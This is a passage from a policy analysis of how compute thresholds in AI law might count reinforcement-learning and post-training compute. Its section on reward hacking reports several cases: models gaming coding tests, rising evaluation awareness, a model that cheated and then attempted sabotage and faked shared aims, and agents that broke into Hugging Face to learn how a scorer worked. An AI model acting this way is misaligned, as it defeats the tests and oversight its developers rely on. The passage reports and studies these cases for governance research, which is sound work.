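Ord also compares RL with pre-training, more tentatively. He cites research suggesting that a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. He estimates that matching this through RL would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute. If so, 1% more pre-training helps a model about as much as 3% more RL. These two increases use the same number of FLOP when RL compute is one-third of pre-training compute. An extra operation therefore improves the model more in RL until RL compute reaches that level, and more in pre-training after that.

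R1-Zero was far below that point, but Grok 4 was well above it if xAI's chart is accurate. RL may therefore add more capability per operation only in models with fairly little RL, which is a problem for any fixed RL weight.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how reliable Ord's figures are. Ord reads his slopes from a few points on charts that OpenAI published without numbers on the compute axis, although he also found a later version of the o1 chart that shows the relative scale. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was such a small part of the budget. Epoch AI cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used. If frontier developers have doubled the slope since o3, the break-even point in the calculation above moves from one-third of pre-training compute to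 two-thirds.

A straight line on these charts can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes a scaling law from Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which performance follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute rises and levels off at a ceiling. Because the curve flattens late, researchers can't locate the ceiling reliably without a very long run. A developer that plans its RL budget in advance may therefore not know how capable the finished model will be.

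How much a model gains from RL also depends on its pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning* tested this with chess, where researchers can train many small models from scratch. Models with more pre-training improved faster during RL, and a test with a one-billion-parameter mathematics model showed the same pattern. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that at Cursor, too, a base model with lower pre-training error did better after RL.

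For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. But *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which uses a simplified mathematical model of training, finds that the best share rises at first and then falls. Both studies are far from frontier scale, so a regulator cannot infer from either what share to expect from a large developer.

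Two RL runs with equal compute can give different results. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compares runs that use similar total FLOP but divide it differently among generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring. Runs that used much of their compute on rollouts left too little for learning from them, while runs that used much of it on updates could explore too few solutions. Results also vary with the choice of tasks and algorithms, which Epoch AI acknowledges may account for most of the progress in reasoning models so far.

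### Longer thinking

RL changes how much computation a model uses to answer a question, which makes its effect hard to isolate. R1-Zero's answers grew to thousands of tokens over its training run as the model began to check its work and try other approaches, which DeepSeek had not trained it to do by example. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length during training, at step 8,200, answer length and accuracy both jumped. Some of the gain in R1-Zero's score therefore came from using more computation per question.

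Ord argues that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer thinking. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from 3.6. When both reasoned at equal length, 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from its ability to make good use of roughly 30 times as much reasoning.

However, RL doesn't have to produce long answers. Xiaomi had a grader compare the successful attempts at each task and favour the more efficient ones, which pushed MiMo-V2.6 towards shorter solutions. *Budget Internalization* (2026) finds that RL under a fixed length cap makes a model more accurate within the cap but reduces how much it gains from thinking for longer. This evidence is preliminary, since only the main comparison repeats the training from three random starting points, but it suggests that two models with equal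 RL compute could gain quite different amounts from more inference.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that inference accounts for much of the gain, but it points out that RL can also teach a model to complete tasks that it would previously have failed with any amount of inference compute. The cost of using a fixed level of capability also falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first becomes able to do it would cost $500 two years later. The high price of running a new model may therefore delay a dangerous use by only a year or two.

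### From capability to autonomy

RL may improve autonomy in particular because it makes models more reliable. In the chess experiments, RL raised the share of puzzles that models solved on the first attempt. For the larger models, it barely changed the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it. RL therefore mostly made the models more reliable at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, though on some hard puzzles it also led them to make correct moves they had almost never made before.

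Reliability is especially valuable on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the task 54% of the time. A single mistake is less likely to ruin a real task, because a model can often notice and correct it. RL can train that skill too.

Developers also use RL to teach skills that matter mainly in long tasks. Cursor trained Composer 1.5 to summarize its work when it ran out of room for more text, so that it could continue from the summary. Xiaomi's rollouts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and in many of them the model worked with software tools in a simulated workplace.

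The results so far are consistent with a link between RL and autonomy. o3, trained with ten times o1's RL compute, did much better than o1 on software and coding tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work unaided. Cursor trained Composer 1.5 from the same pre-trained model as Composer 1, with RL scaled up twentyfold, and reports that the largest improvements on its own benchmark were on challenging tasks. On the harder tasks in a later version of that benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2, which started from the same open model. Xiaomi's DeepSWE scores come closest to a controlled comparison, because they were all taken from one model at different points in its RL run, so its pre-training was the same throughout.

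None of these comparisons measures a time horizon at several levels of RL compute with pre-training held constant, so the link between the two is an inference, though a fairly strong one. o3's advantage over o1 could come as much from better training tasks or algorithms as from the extra compute. A developer could test the link by saving copies of a model at several points in an RL run and measuring each copy's time horizon. Epoch AI also considers it highly uncertain how well reasoning training in mathematics and coding carries over to fields where answers are harder to check. The biological risks that concern lawmakers may depend on some of those fields.

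### Reward hacking and other misbehaviour

RL sometimes rewards cheating. Xiaomi found in early experiments that MiMo tended towards reward hacking. In one task, the model had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a tool for testing software. It installed a newer version, which already contained the fix, and read that version's source code. In another task, it looked up the history of a bug report to find the original repair. Both methods could pass the automatic tests, so RL would have reinforced them.

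Xiaomi removed traces of the solutions from the training environments, cut off network access and had another AI agent look for remaining ways to cheat. The agent found many that the developers had not seen during training, and Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent found no more. The company also kept auditing rollouts during reinforcement learning, since a model can discover new shortcuts as it improves, and gave no reward for attempts where it confirmed cheating.

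The kind of reward affects how much a model cheats. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek scored R1's answers with fixed rules because it had found reward models susceptible to hacking in large-scale RL. It used reward models for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. This is direct evidence that longer RL can make behaviour worse when the model can exploit the reward, but it doesn't show that more RL with a reliable scorer would have the same effect.

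In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model's evaluation awareness, meaning how often its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, rose during one experimental RL run at OpenAI. It went from 2% to 20.6%. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, though it isn't misbehaviour itself. A single run also can't show whether the amount of RL or the tasks in it caused the rise.

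Anthropic's 2025 work on reward hacking in production RL gives stronger evidence that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on coding tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers framed cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that the setting in which RL rewards a behaviour can matter more than the number of operations used in training.

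The most serious public incident is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. That resembles reward hacking, so RL is a plausible cause. But METR's finding about the attack's purpose doesn't establish that RL caused the attack or that less RL would have prevented it.

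Developers also use RL to make models safer. For R1, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, then used its scores in RL to discourage harmful answers. The scores covered R1's reasoning as well as its final answer. Xiaomi, by contrast, used part of its RL run to train MiMo-V2.6 to trigger known security flaws in real software, a skill the company describes as a foundation for developing attacks.

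## Giving reinforcement-learning compute extra weight

If an operation in RL adds more capability than an operation in pre-training, a law could count it more than once. The rule would be:

weighted total = other training compute + w × RL compute

A model would come under the law once its weighted total passed the threshold. When w = 1, the weighted total is the plain sum used in current law.

No published proposal seems to fix a value for w. Epoch AI and its co-writers provide much of the argument for one, but they think researchers understand the separate contributions of different kinds of training too poorly to build a robust metric from them. The formula and all the values of w below are therefore illustrations.

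### Deriving a weight

One way to derive w starts from the compute-equivalent gain, g. This is how many times more pre-training compute a model without RL would need to perform as well as the model with it. Suppose a developer uses P operations for pre-training and R for RL, and the finished model performs like one with g × P of pre-training and no RL. The weighted total should then equal gP. Setting P + wR = gP gives:

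w = (g − 1) × P / R

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites a gain of 10 for reasoning models on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of the AIME competition, but did not measure it himself. He was a fellow with MIRI's Technical Governance Team and wrote in his own name. With g = 10, w is 90 if RL took 10% as much compute as pre-training, and 45 if it took 20%. If the two stages took equal compute and g were still 10, w would be 9.

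Both inputs are uncertain. Published figures for DeepSeek's R1 put its RL compute between 5% and 20% of pre-training compute, so a gain of 10 would mean a weight of 180 at the 5% figure and 45 at the 20% figure. A regulator would have even less information about most other developers.

The gain of 10 also includes the effect of longer reasoning. In data that Ruiloba Portilla compiled, models needed about 111,000 tokens of inference to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models with a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million. Using 14 times as many tokens made up for a tenfold shortfall in training. Reasoning models write much longer answers than the models in the original comparison, so a large part of their gain may come from inference. RL is partly responsible for that, since it trains a model to use the extra tokens, but setting w = 90 attributes the whole gain to RL. The token figures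 are rough because they average the ten best models in each range of compute instead of varying one model's training.

### Why no single number fits

The formula for w contains the ratio P/R, so the right weight changes with RL's share of training. A constant w would be right for every model only if each operation of RL compute added the same amount to g.

RL seems to have diminishing returns. *PRISM* (2026) tracked two models, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, through 960 steps of RL. Most of the change in the models' parameters came in the first 200 to 400 steps. In Nemotron-H's attention layers, 80% of the total change had happened by step 400. If every step used the same amount of compute, the remaining 58% of the compute produced only 20% of the change. A change in parameters isn't the same as a gain in capability, but benchmark scores also rose fastest in the early steps.

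Ord roughly estimates that 3% more RL compute helps about as much as 1% more pre-training compute, which implies that g grows with the cube root of RL compute. The table compares that assumption with a constant gain, taking g = 10 at an RL share of 10% in both cases.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training | w if g stays at 10 | g on Ord's estimate | w on Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4.6 | 364 |
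| 10% | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 20% | 45 | 12.6 | 58 |
| 100% | 9 | 21.5 | 21 |

By Ord's estimate, the right weight still falls about eighteenfold from the first row to the last. A weight based on a model with little RL would therefore greatly overstate the capability of a model with a lot of RL. Thomson-1.0-Large, the Thomson Reuters model for legal and tax work, used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of RL. At w = 90, its RL alone would count as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

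The gain also depends on what the tests measure. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* trained small models on mathematics with five kinds of reward and similar compute budgets. Final answers were generally most accurate in the runs that put the most compute into updates. For three of the rewards, a separate judge model also scored the quality of the reasoning, and it gave higher scores to runs with fewer updates. A regulator could therefore get two values of g from the same set of models. The evidence is thin, since the best accuracy for each reward ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, and chance could explain that spread.

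Ruiloba Portilla finds larger differences between tasks when he compares two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model, which took nine times as much compute to train, gained about five times as much per extra reasoning token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. On tau2-bench, a tool-use test, the smaller model gained more. These gains come from longer reasoning, not from RL, but published values of g include such gains.

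Finally, the results of RL depend on the model it starts from. *PRISM* compared RL on base models with RL on models that had first gone through mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. RL changed the parameters by amounts within 20% of each other, but the resulting models performed differently. One possible reason is that post-training selects or sharpens skills already latent in the pre-trained model, a view that fits the results of *Neural Thickets* (2026).

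The weighting formula does not account for this because it adds RL compute to pre-training compute, whereas g multiplies pre-training compute. Suppose a developer pre-trains a weak model with 10^23 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP on RL. At w = 5 the total is 1.01 × 10^25, as if RL had made the pre-training 101 times as effective. A legislature could limit the error by capping the weighted total at, for example, ten times pre-training compute, so that this model would count as 10^24. The cap would need its own justification, which would rest on the same uncertain estimates of g.

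### A small model with a lot of RL

Giving RL compute extra weight is most useful for a model with modest pre-training and a long RL run. For example, a developer could pre-train a model with 20 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and then use 3 × 10^24 FLOP on RL. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the RL run would cover about 19 trillion rollout tokens.

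Without weighting, the model's compute totals 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25. If RL compute is multiplied by a weight w, the total becomes 1.8 × 10^24 + w × 3 × 10^24, which reaches the threshold at w ≈ 2.7. This is far lower than the weights above because RL makes up most of the model's compute.

By the same derivation, a weight of 2.7 implies g ≈ 5.6, meaning that RL made the model as capable as one with 5.6 times the pre-training. This is less than the reported gain of 10, so by that measure the weight isn't excessive. But the reported gain includes the effect of longer thinking, so it doesn't prove that 2.7 is low enough.

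Under the American threshold of 10^26, the same model would cross only at w ≈ 33, which assumes a gain of about 56. No plausible weight is that high. In California, New York and Illinois, a weight would mainly affect models already fairly close to the threshold.

Weighting also magnifies disagreements about how to count RL compute. If the law counted only updates, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the model's RL compute would be 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. With w = 3, its weighted total would be 8.55 × 10^24, below the threshold. Under the most inclusive formula, at 12 FLOP per parameter per token, its RL compute would be 4.5 × 10^24 and its weighted total 1.53 × 10^25, above the threshold. A law with a weight would therefore need a much more exact definition of RL compute than current law has.

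### Ways to set the weight

The simplest version would set a single weight in the statute. Developers would know it before they began training, and anyone who accepted their RL compute figures could recalculate the weighted total. But the legislature would have to choose a weight from the evidence above, and it would become less accurate as RL's share and methods changed. A low value such as 3 is easier to defend than 45 or 90 because it would do less damage if returns to RL turned out to be small.

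A regulator could instead set the weight and revise it. To estimate g, it could test several models before and after RL, then work out how much pre-training would have produced the same improvement. The JRC study *Training Compute Thresholds* discusses experiments of this kind for algorithmic efficiency in general. It notes that they are prohibitively expensive at frontier scale and raises the question of whether enforcement authorities could have dedicated resources for them. Developers would probably have to supply most of the data, and the study warns that they might disclose information strategically to influence a threshold review. They would have the same reason to argue for a low w.

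The Commission can update the EU's threshold and the benchmarks and indicators for assessing capability, but it's unclear whether it can also add a weight for reinforcement-learning compute. Article 51 refers to an amount of computation measured in FLOP, which a weighted total would not be. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, but a weight that changed that often could change during a training run, which would make the rule less predictable.

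A more precise rule would give different kinds of RL different weights. Long tasks in which a model works with tools might have a weight of 3, and preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people like, a weight of 1. This fits the evidence that RL on long tasks does more for autonomy. But RL runs often mix several kinds of task, so the compute in each run would have to be divided among them, which would give developers more chances to relabel it. Long tasks also count for more even without a weight, because they use more compute. Xiaomi's rollouts averaged more than 100,000 tokens, so each one uses about a hundred times as much compute as a 1,000-token chat answer from the same model.

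The last option uses no weight and lowers the threshold for everyone. The table compares these options for three imaginary models, in units of 10^24 FLOP. A total above 10 crosses the EU's threshold.

| Model | Pre-training | RL on long tasks | Preference tuning | Plain total | w = 3 for all RL | w = 3 for long tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with a lot of RL | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
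| Large chat model | 9.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| Older general model | 6.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 6.05 | 6.15 | 6.05 |

The single weight covers the small model and the chat model, while the weight by task covers only the small one. To cover the small model without a weight, the EU would have to lower its threshold below 4.8 × 10^24, which would cover all three models.

Erben and colleagues argue against sharply reducing the compute threshold. They expect a reduction to overload regulators without reliably identifying the most advanced models, and they would rather raise the threshold to 10^26 so that it covers only the top 10 to 20. Their projections of how many models would exceed even the current threshold range from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. They also argue that compute thresholds would stop working if developers reused old pre-trained models and improved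 them with post-training that took little compute, though in 2025 they saw no sign of this. Cursor's reuse of one open model for successive releases looks like a partial example, but its post-training took considerable compute.

A large advantage of a lower threshold is that nobody has to separate RL from other training. This is one of the JRC study's reasons for preferring hardware-based counts. If RL and other work share chips, the hardware records don't show how many operations belong to each. A developer might have to reserve hardware for RL to produce a separate figure, and the study notes that this could slow communication between chips.

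A weight is worth that trouble only if developers differ in the share of compute they devote to RL. If every model used equal amounts of RL and pre-training compute, w = 5 would triple every total, and the EU could get the same result by dividing its threshold by three. RL's share now varies widely, so a weight and a lower threshold would cover different models. If developers converge on a similar share, the case for a weight becomes much weaker.

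### Safety training

If all RL compute got the same extra weight, RL that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests would count toward the threshold at the same rate as RL that makes it better at hacking. A developer just below the threshold would therefore have a reason to do less safety training.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would let developers leave out activities done only to reduce risks to society that don't also improve capabilities. Examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests and testing for national-security risks. The paper acknowledges that safety work and capability work are hard to separate and that some companies pass off one as the other. It would therefore have developers justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors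 could check.

Erben and colleagues caution against exempting safety training. They argue that regulators often can't distinguish it clearly from capability training, that safety techniques can improve capabilities, and that exemptions would make the definition of training compute less coherent.

Weighting makes this dispute more important because an exemption then removes more compute from the total. At w = 2.8, the small model above has a weighted total of 1.02 × 10^25. If its developer could classify a tenth of the RL as safety training and leave it out, the total would fall by about 8 × 10^23 to 9.4 × 10^24, and the law would no longer cover the model. In an unweighted count, the same exemption would remove only 3 × 10^23. Even counting that tenth without the weight, instead of leaving it out, would lower the weighted total to 9.7 × 10^24.

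Safety training that a developer runs separately may use too little compute for the extra weight to matter. The JRC study estimates that preference tuning for Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training. Even at w = 90, that tuning would add only about 0.1% to the total. It raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2, a small gain in capabilities that is consistent with the study's warning.

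The difficult cases are long RL runs in which a developer rewards useful and safe behaviour together, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of training R1. These runs would fail the test that Casper and colleagues propose, because their purpose isn't only to reduce risk. The two positions therefore differ less than they appear to. With a weight in place, it seems better to have no general exemption and to accept that safety training will add a little to a developer's counted compute. A developer could still ask for an exemption for a separate safety-training run if tests before and after it showed no gain in capability.

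European law may complicate this because Recital 111 refers to activities that enhance capabilities, so a developer could argue that refusal training doesn't count at all. The higher w is, the more a developer would gain from that argument.

### Substitutes for RL

A developer can also reduce its weighted total by replacing RL with a similar method that has a lower weight. The closest substitute is fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions. As *Neural Thickets* explains, the aim is for the model to solve problems on its first attempt that previously took it several, which is also much of what RL does.

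If this method counted as fine-tuning, its compute would have a weight of 1. If the developer of the small model then moved half of its RL budget, 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, to this method, the total with w = 3 would fall from 1.08 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^24, although the number of operations hadn't changed. The new model might be somewhat weaker, but the developer would avoid the threshold. With an unweighted count, switching methods would not lower the total.

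A developer could also avoid extra weight by putting more compute into training a better reward model and less into rollouts, since the Commission's guidelines in effect give reward-model training a weight of zero. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers credited strong reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Regulators could widen the definition, for instance by applying the weight to any training on outputs that the model generated and a scorer selected. For the basic count, Casper and colleagues go further and would include everything a developer uses to build a model, such as teacher models, the creation of training data and rejected versions. Counting all of this would close many of the gaps, but giving it all extra weight would be hard to justify. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's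 phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, and there is no reason to think each of those operations was worth several ordinary ones. A sensible compromise would be to count these activities at a weight of 1 and apply w only to training on the model's own scored attempts. Developers could still lower their count by training on another model's outputs instead.

### Capability and risk

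Even a perfect w would only make the total a better measure of capability. A model that is excellent at competition mathematics may pose little danger, while a much weaker one could help someone make a pathogen. Erben and colleagues say the relationship between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood. They add that it changes over time because society can develop defences against once-dangerous capabilities.

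The paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, gives a partial answer, which is that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures have greater consequences. This supports using capability as a guide to risk in general, but not giving RL in mathematics the same weight as RL in cybersecurity.

A better defence is that the threshold is only a filter, so some mistakes are acceptable if a later stage corrects them. In the EU, the developer of a harmless mathematics model could try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission could designate a dangerous model that fell below the threshold because of a low weight.

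The case for extra weight is also weaker in Europe because the Commission can already designate the small model described above. But the Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it, whereas a threshold requires the developer to report the model. California has no power to designate, so it has a greater need for an accurate count of compute, but the small model would stay below its threshold at any weight the evidence could support.

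## A separate threshold for post-training

A threshold for post-training alone can be absolute, such as 10^24 FLOP for every model, or relative, such as a third of the compute used to train the original model. Either way, regulators don't have to decide how many pre-training operations one RL operation is worth, which is the main difficulty with weighting RL compute.

### What a separate threshold adds

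Weighting RL compute more heavily raises a model's total, but the total can cross a threshold only once. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and uses another 5 × 10^24 on RL in 2027. The model was already above the EU's threshold before the RL run, so the run can't make it cross, whatever the weight. Under a separate post-training threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the run would create a new duty, such as reassessing the model before releasing the new version.

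A separate threshold is also easier to apply when a developer starts from someone else's model, as Cursor did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor could check whether it had crossed an absolute post-training threshold using only its own records, but to calculate a cumulative total it would also need to know how much compute Moonshot had used.

The small model with a lot of RL used 3 × 10^24 FLOP in post-training. No plausible weight could bring it under the American laws, but a post-training threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover it in California as well as in Europe. Its developer couldn't avoid the threshold by replacing RL with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, because both count equally as post-training.

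However, developers could exploit the boundary between pre-training and post-training. Many now have a middle stage that could count as either, and a developer could also move some RL into pre-training. A law would have to define where pre-training ends, and that definition would matter more than it does under a threshold on total training compute.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The strictest version of the idea comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build such systems safely, which might take decades. The draft agreement sets separate limits for training runs in general and for post-training.

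| Size of run | What the coalition would do |
|---|---|
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | Require approval in advance and monitor the run |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allow it without approval |

For a run in the monitored range, the developer's government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. It could also make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

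The post-training limit exists because of older models. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the parameters of many of these models, so a government can't stop people from using them. The team thinks a government could still stop people from changing them substantially, so the agreement would let people keep using these models and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP.

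Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but their *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that developers can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. They don't know how much compute a dangerous model would take, so they set their compute limits well below the frontier. They also expected one or two years to pass before such an agreement took effect, and they cite research finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. They describe their numbers as best guesses and acknowledge many uncertainties about how post-training compute affects performance.

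The 10^23 FLOP limit is less restrictive than it looks. R1-Zero's RL run, which made the model far better at mathematics, probably took at most about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. With the inspectors' approval, a developer could do the same to another old model without reaching the limit.

The definition of post-training is more useful to lawmakers than the FLOP limit. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer couldn't escape the lower limit by calling its work continued pre-training. The draft is less clear about new models. Its wording prohibits any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, but according to the commentary, the team meant the limit for older models. If a developer pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then used 2 × 10^23 on RL, the wording would prohibit the second run, although the total would be well below 10^24.

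MIRI's agreement would stop training that exceeds its limits, whereas current law lets a developer that crosses a threshold keep training. MIRI's team accepts the loss of useful models because it believes superintelligence could cause human extinction, so its argument for a ban at 10^23 doesn't justify a reporting requirement at the same figure. A legislature that only wanted to examine heavily post-trained models more closely could choose a higher figure and tolerate more mistakes.

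### Europe's one-third rule

The EU already has a relative threshold for modified models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the "provider" of the new version, and takes on the legal duties of that role, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission treats exceeding that threshold as an indication that the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

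Normally, the new provider only has duties relating to the modification, such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models, because the original developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would affect the risk.

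A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. These are roughly the lowest thresholds that could apply to models trained with more than 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, so a modifier usually doesn't get a higher threshold by not knowing the original compute.

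The rule doesn't apply to a developer that post-trains its own model. The Commission considers everything the original developer does after the main pre-training run, before or after release, to be part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, gives the same interpretation. The compute the developer uses for post-training counts toward the model's cumulative total, which the developer must keep tracking after release. If the total was already above 10^25, more RL doesn't trigger a new classification, but the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues throughout the model's life.

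The same RL run can therefore have different legal effects depending on who carries it out. Suppose a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a later RL run uses 1.2 × 10^25, or 40% of the original compute. An outside company that carried out the run would become a provider with its own duty to notify the Commission, whereas the original developer would only have to include the change in its continuing risk assessment. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's paid interface, it may be unclear which of them made the modification, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters.

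The rule can also leave a gap below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which would trigger a presumption of systemic risk if one developer had done all the training. But the second company added only 22% as much compute as the first used, less than the one-third in the Commission's criterion, so it doesn't count as a provider. The first company's model is still below the main threshold. However, the one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission could designate the modified model if it learned about it.

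### Larger models get larger allowances

The Commission's draft guidelines proposed an absolute threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final guidelines made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, for example, a model with 20 billion active parameters would reach an absolute threshold of 10^24 FLOP after about 6 trillion rollout tokens, while a model with 400 billion would reach it after about 0.3 trillion.

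This reasoning justifies adjusting for a model's size, but the one-third rule also adjusts for how much data the original developer trained it on. Pre-training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a third of it is 2 FLOP per parameter per token. At 8 FLOP per parameter per rollout token, an RL run crosses the threshold when it uses a quarter as many tokens as pre-training did. If the original developer had trained the same model on twice as much data, a modifier could do twice as much RL without becoming a provider, even though each RL step would take the same compute.

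The allowance is therefore largest for the models of most concern. A third of 10^24 FLOP is 3.3 × 10^23, while a third of 5 × 10^26 is 1.7 × 10^26, more than the American threshold for a model's entire training. RL also seems to work better on a strong pre-trained model, so the rule lets modifiers use the most compute where it may have the largest effect.

One-third is a high threshold for RL. Even on the highest estimate of R1's RL compute, another company would not have become a provider by doing that training. Cursor probably would be a provider for Composer 2.5, since its figures imply that later training used more than five times the original model's compute.

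### California's fine-tuning threshold

California's vetoed SB 1047 had an absolute threshold for fine-tuning. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original model's training had to have used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed both compute figures by regulation.

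A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the same fine-tuning figure, without the cost condition. The condition would have made little difference at first, because MIRI's team estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, so 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $30 million.

An even earlier version of California's bill, quoted in thezvi's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, used a relative threshold. A model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original compute no longer counted as a derivative of the original. California therefore moved from a relative threshold to an absolute one, while the Commission did the opposite. Both were mainly trying to decide when responsibility for a modified model should pass to the company that modified it. Neither based its figure on evidence about how much post-training makes a model dangerous.

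Unlike the EU's rule, SB 1047 seems to have covered developers that fine-tuned their own models. Its definition of a developer included anyone whose fine-tuning of a covered model exceeded the threshold, with no exception for the company that built the model. Such a company would have had to put a safety protocol in place before fine-tuning and assess the resulting model before release. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's parameters "by exposing it to additional data". RL probably fits this definition because rollouts are new data, but the bill did not mention RL.

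The table applies the three rules to four cases. It assumes that a company other than the original developer does the post-training, so that the EU's rule can apply. The Thomson Reuters figures include its continued pre-training and use the rough estimate for Qwen3.5 given earlier. The last two models are hypothetical.

| Post-training | Original model (FLOP) | Post-training (FLOP) | Share of original | MIRI's 10^23 | EU's one-third | SB 1047's 3 × 10^25 |
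|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's RL | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^22 | 2% | Below | Below | Below |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 12% | Above | Below | Below |
| Small model, a lot of RL | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 167% | Above | Above | Below |
| Very large model | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 20% | Above | Below | Above |

The EU's rule covers the small model but not the very large one, and SB 1047 does the reverse. An absolute threshold of 10^24 would cover both and leave out the legal model from Thomson Reuters. That seems a better result for a rule about risk. The threshold would still miss a run like R1-Zero's, and one low enough to include it would also cover a lot of ordinary commercial fine-tuning. Regulators can therefore use a post-training threshold to identify unusually large runs, but they can't use it to tell which runs are unusually effective.

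### Many small rounds

A developer could stay below any of these thresholds by dividing its post-training into rounds, unless the law adds up the compute from every round. The EU does this for a model's original developer, counting compute over the model's whole life. For outside modifiers, the EU guidelines refer only to the compute used for "the modification" and have no rule for a series of modifications.

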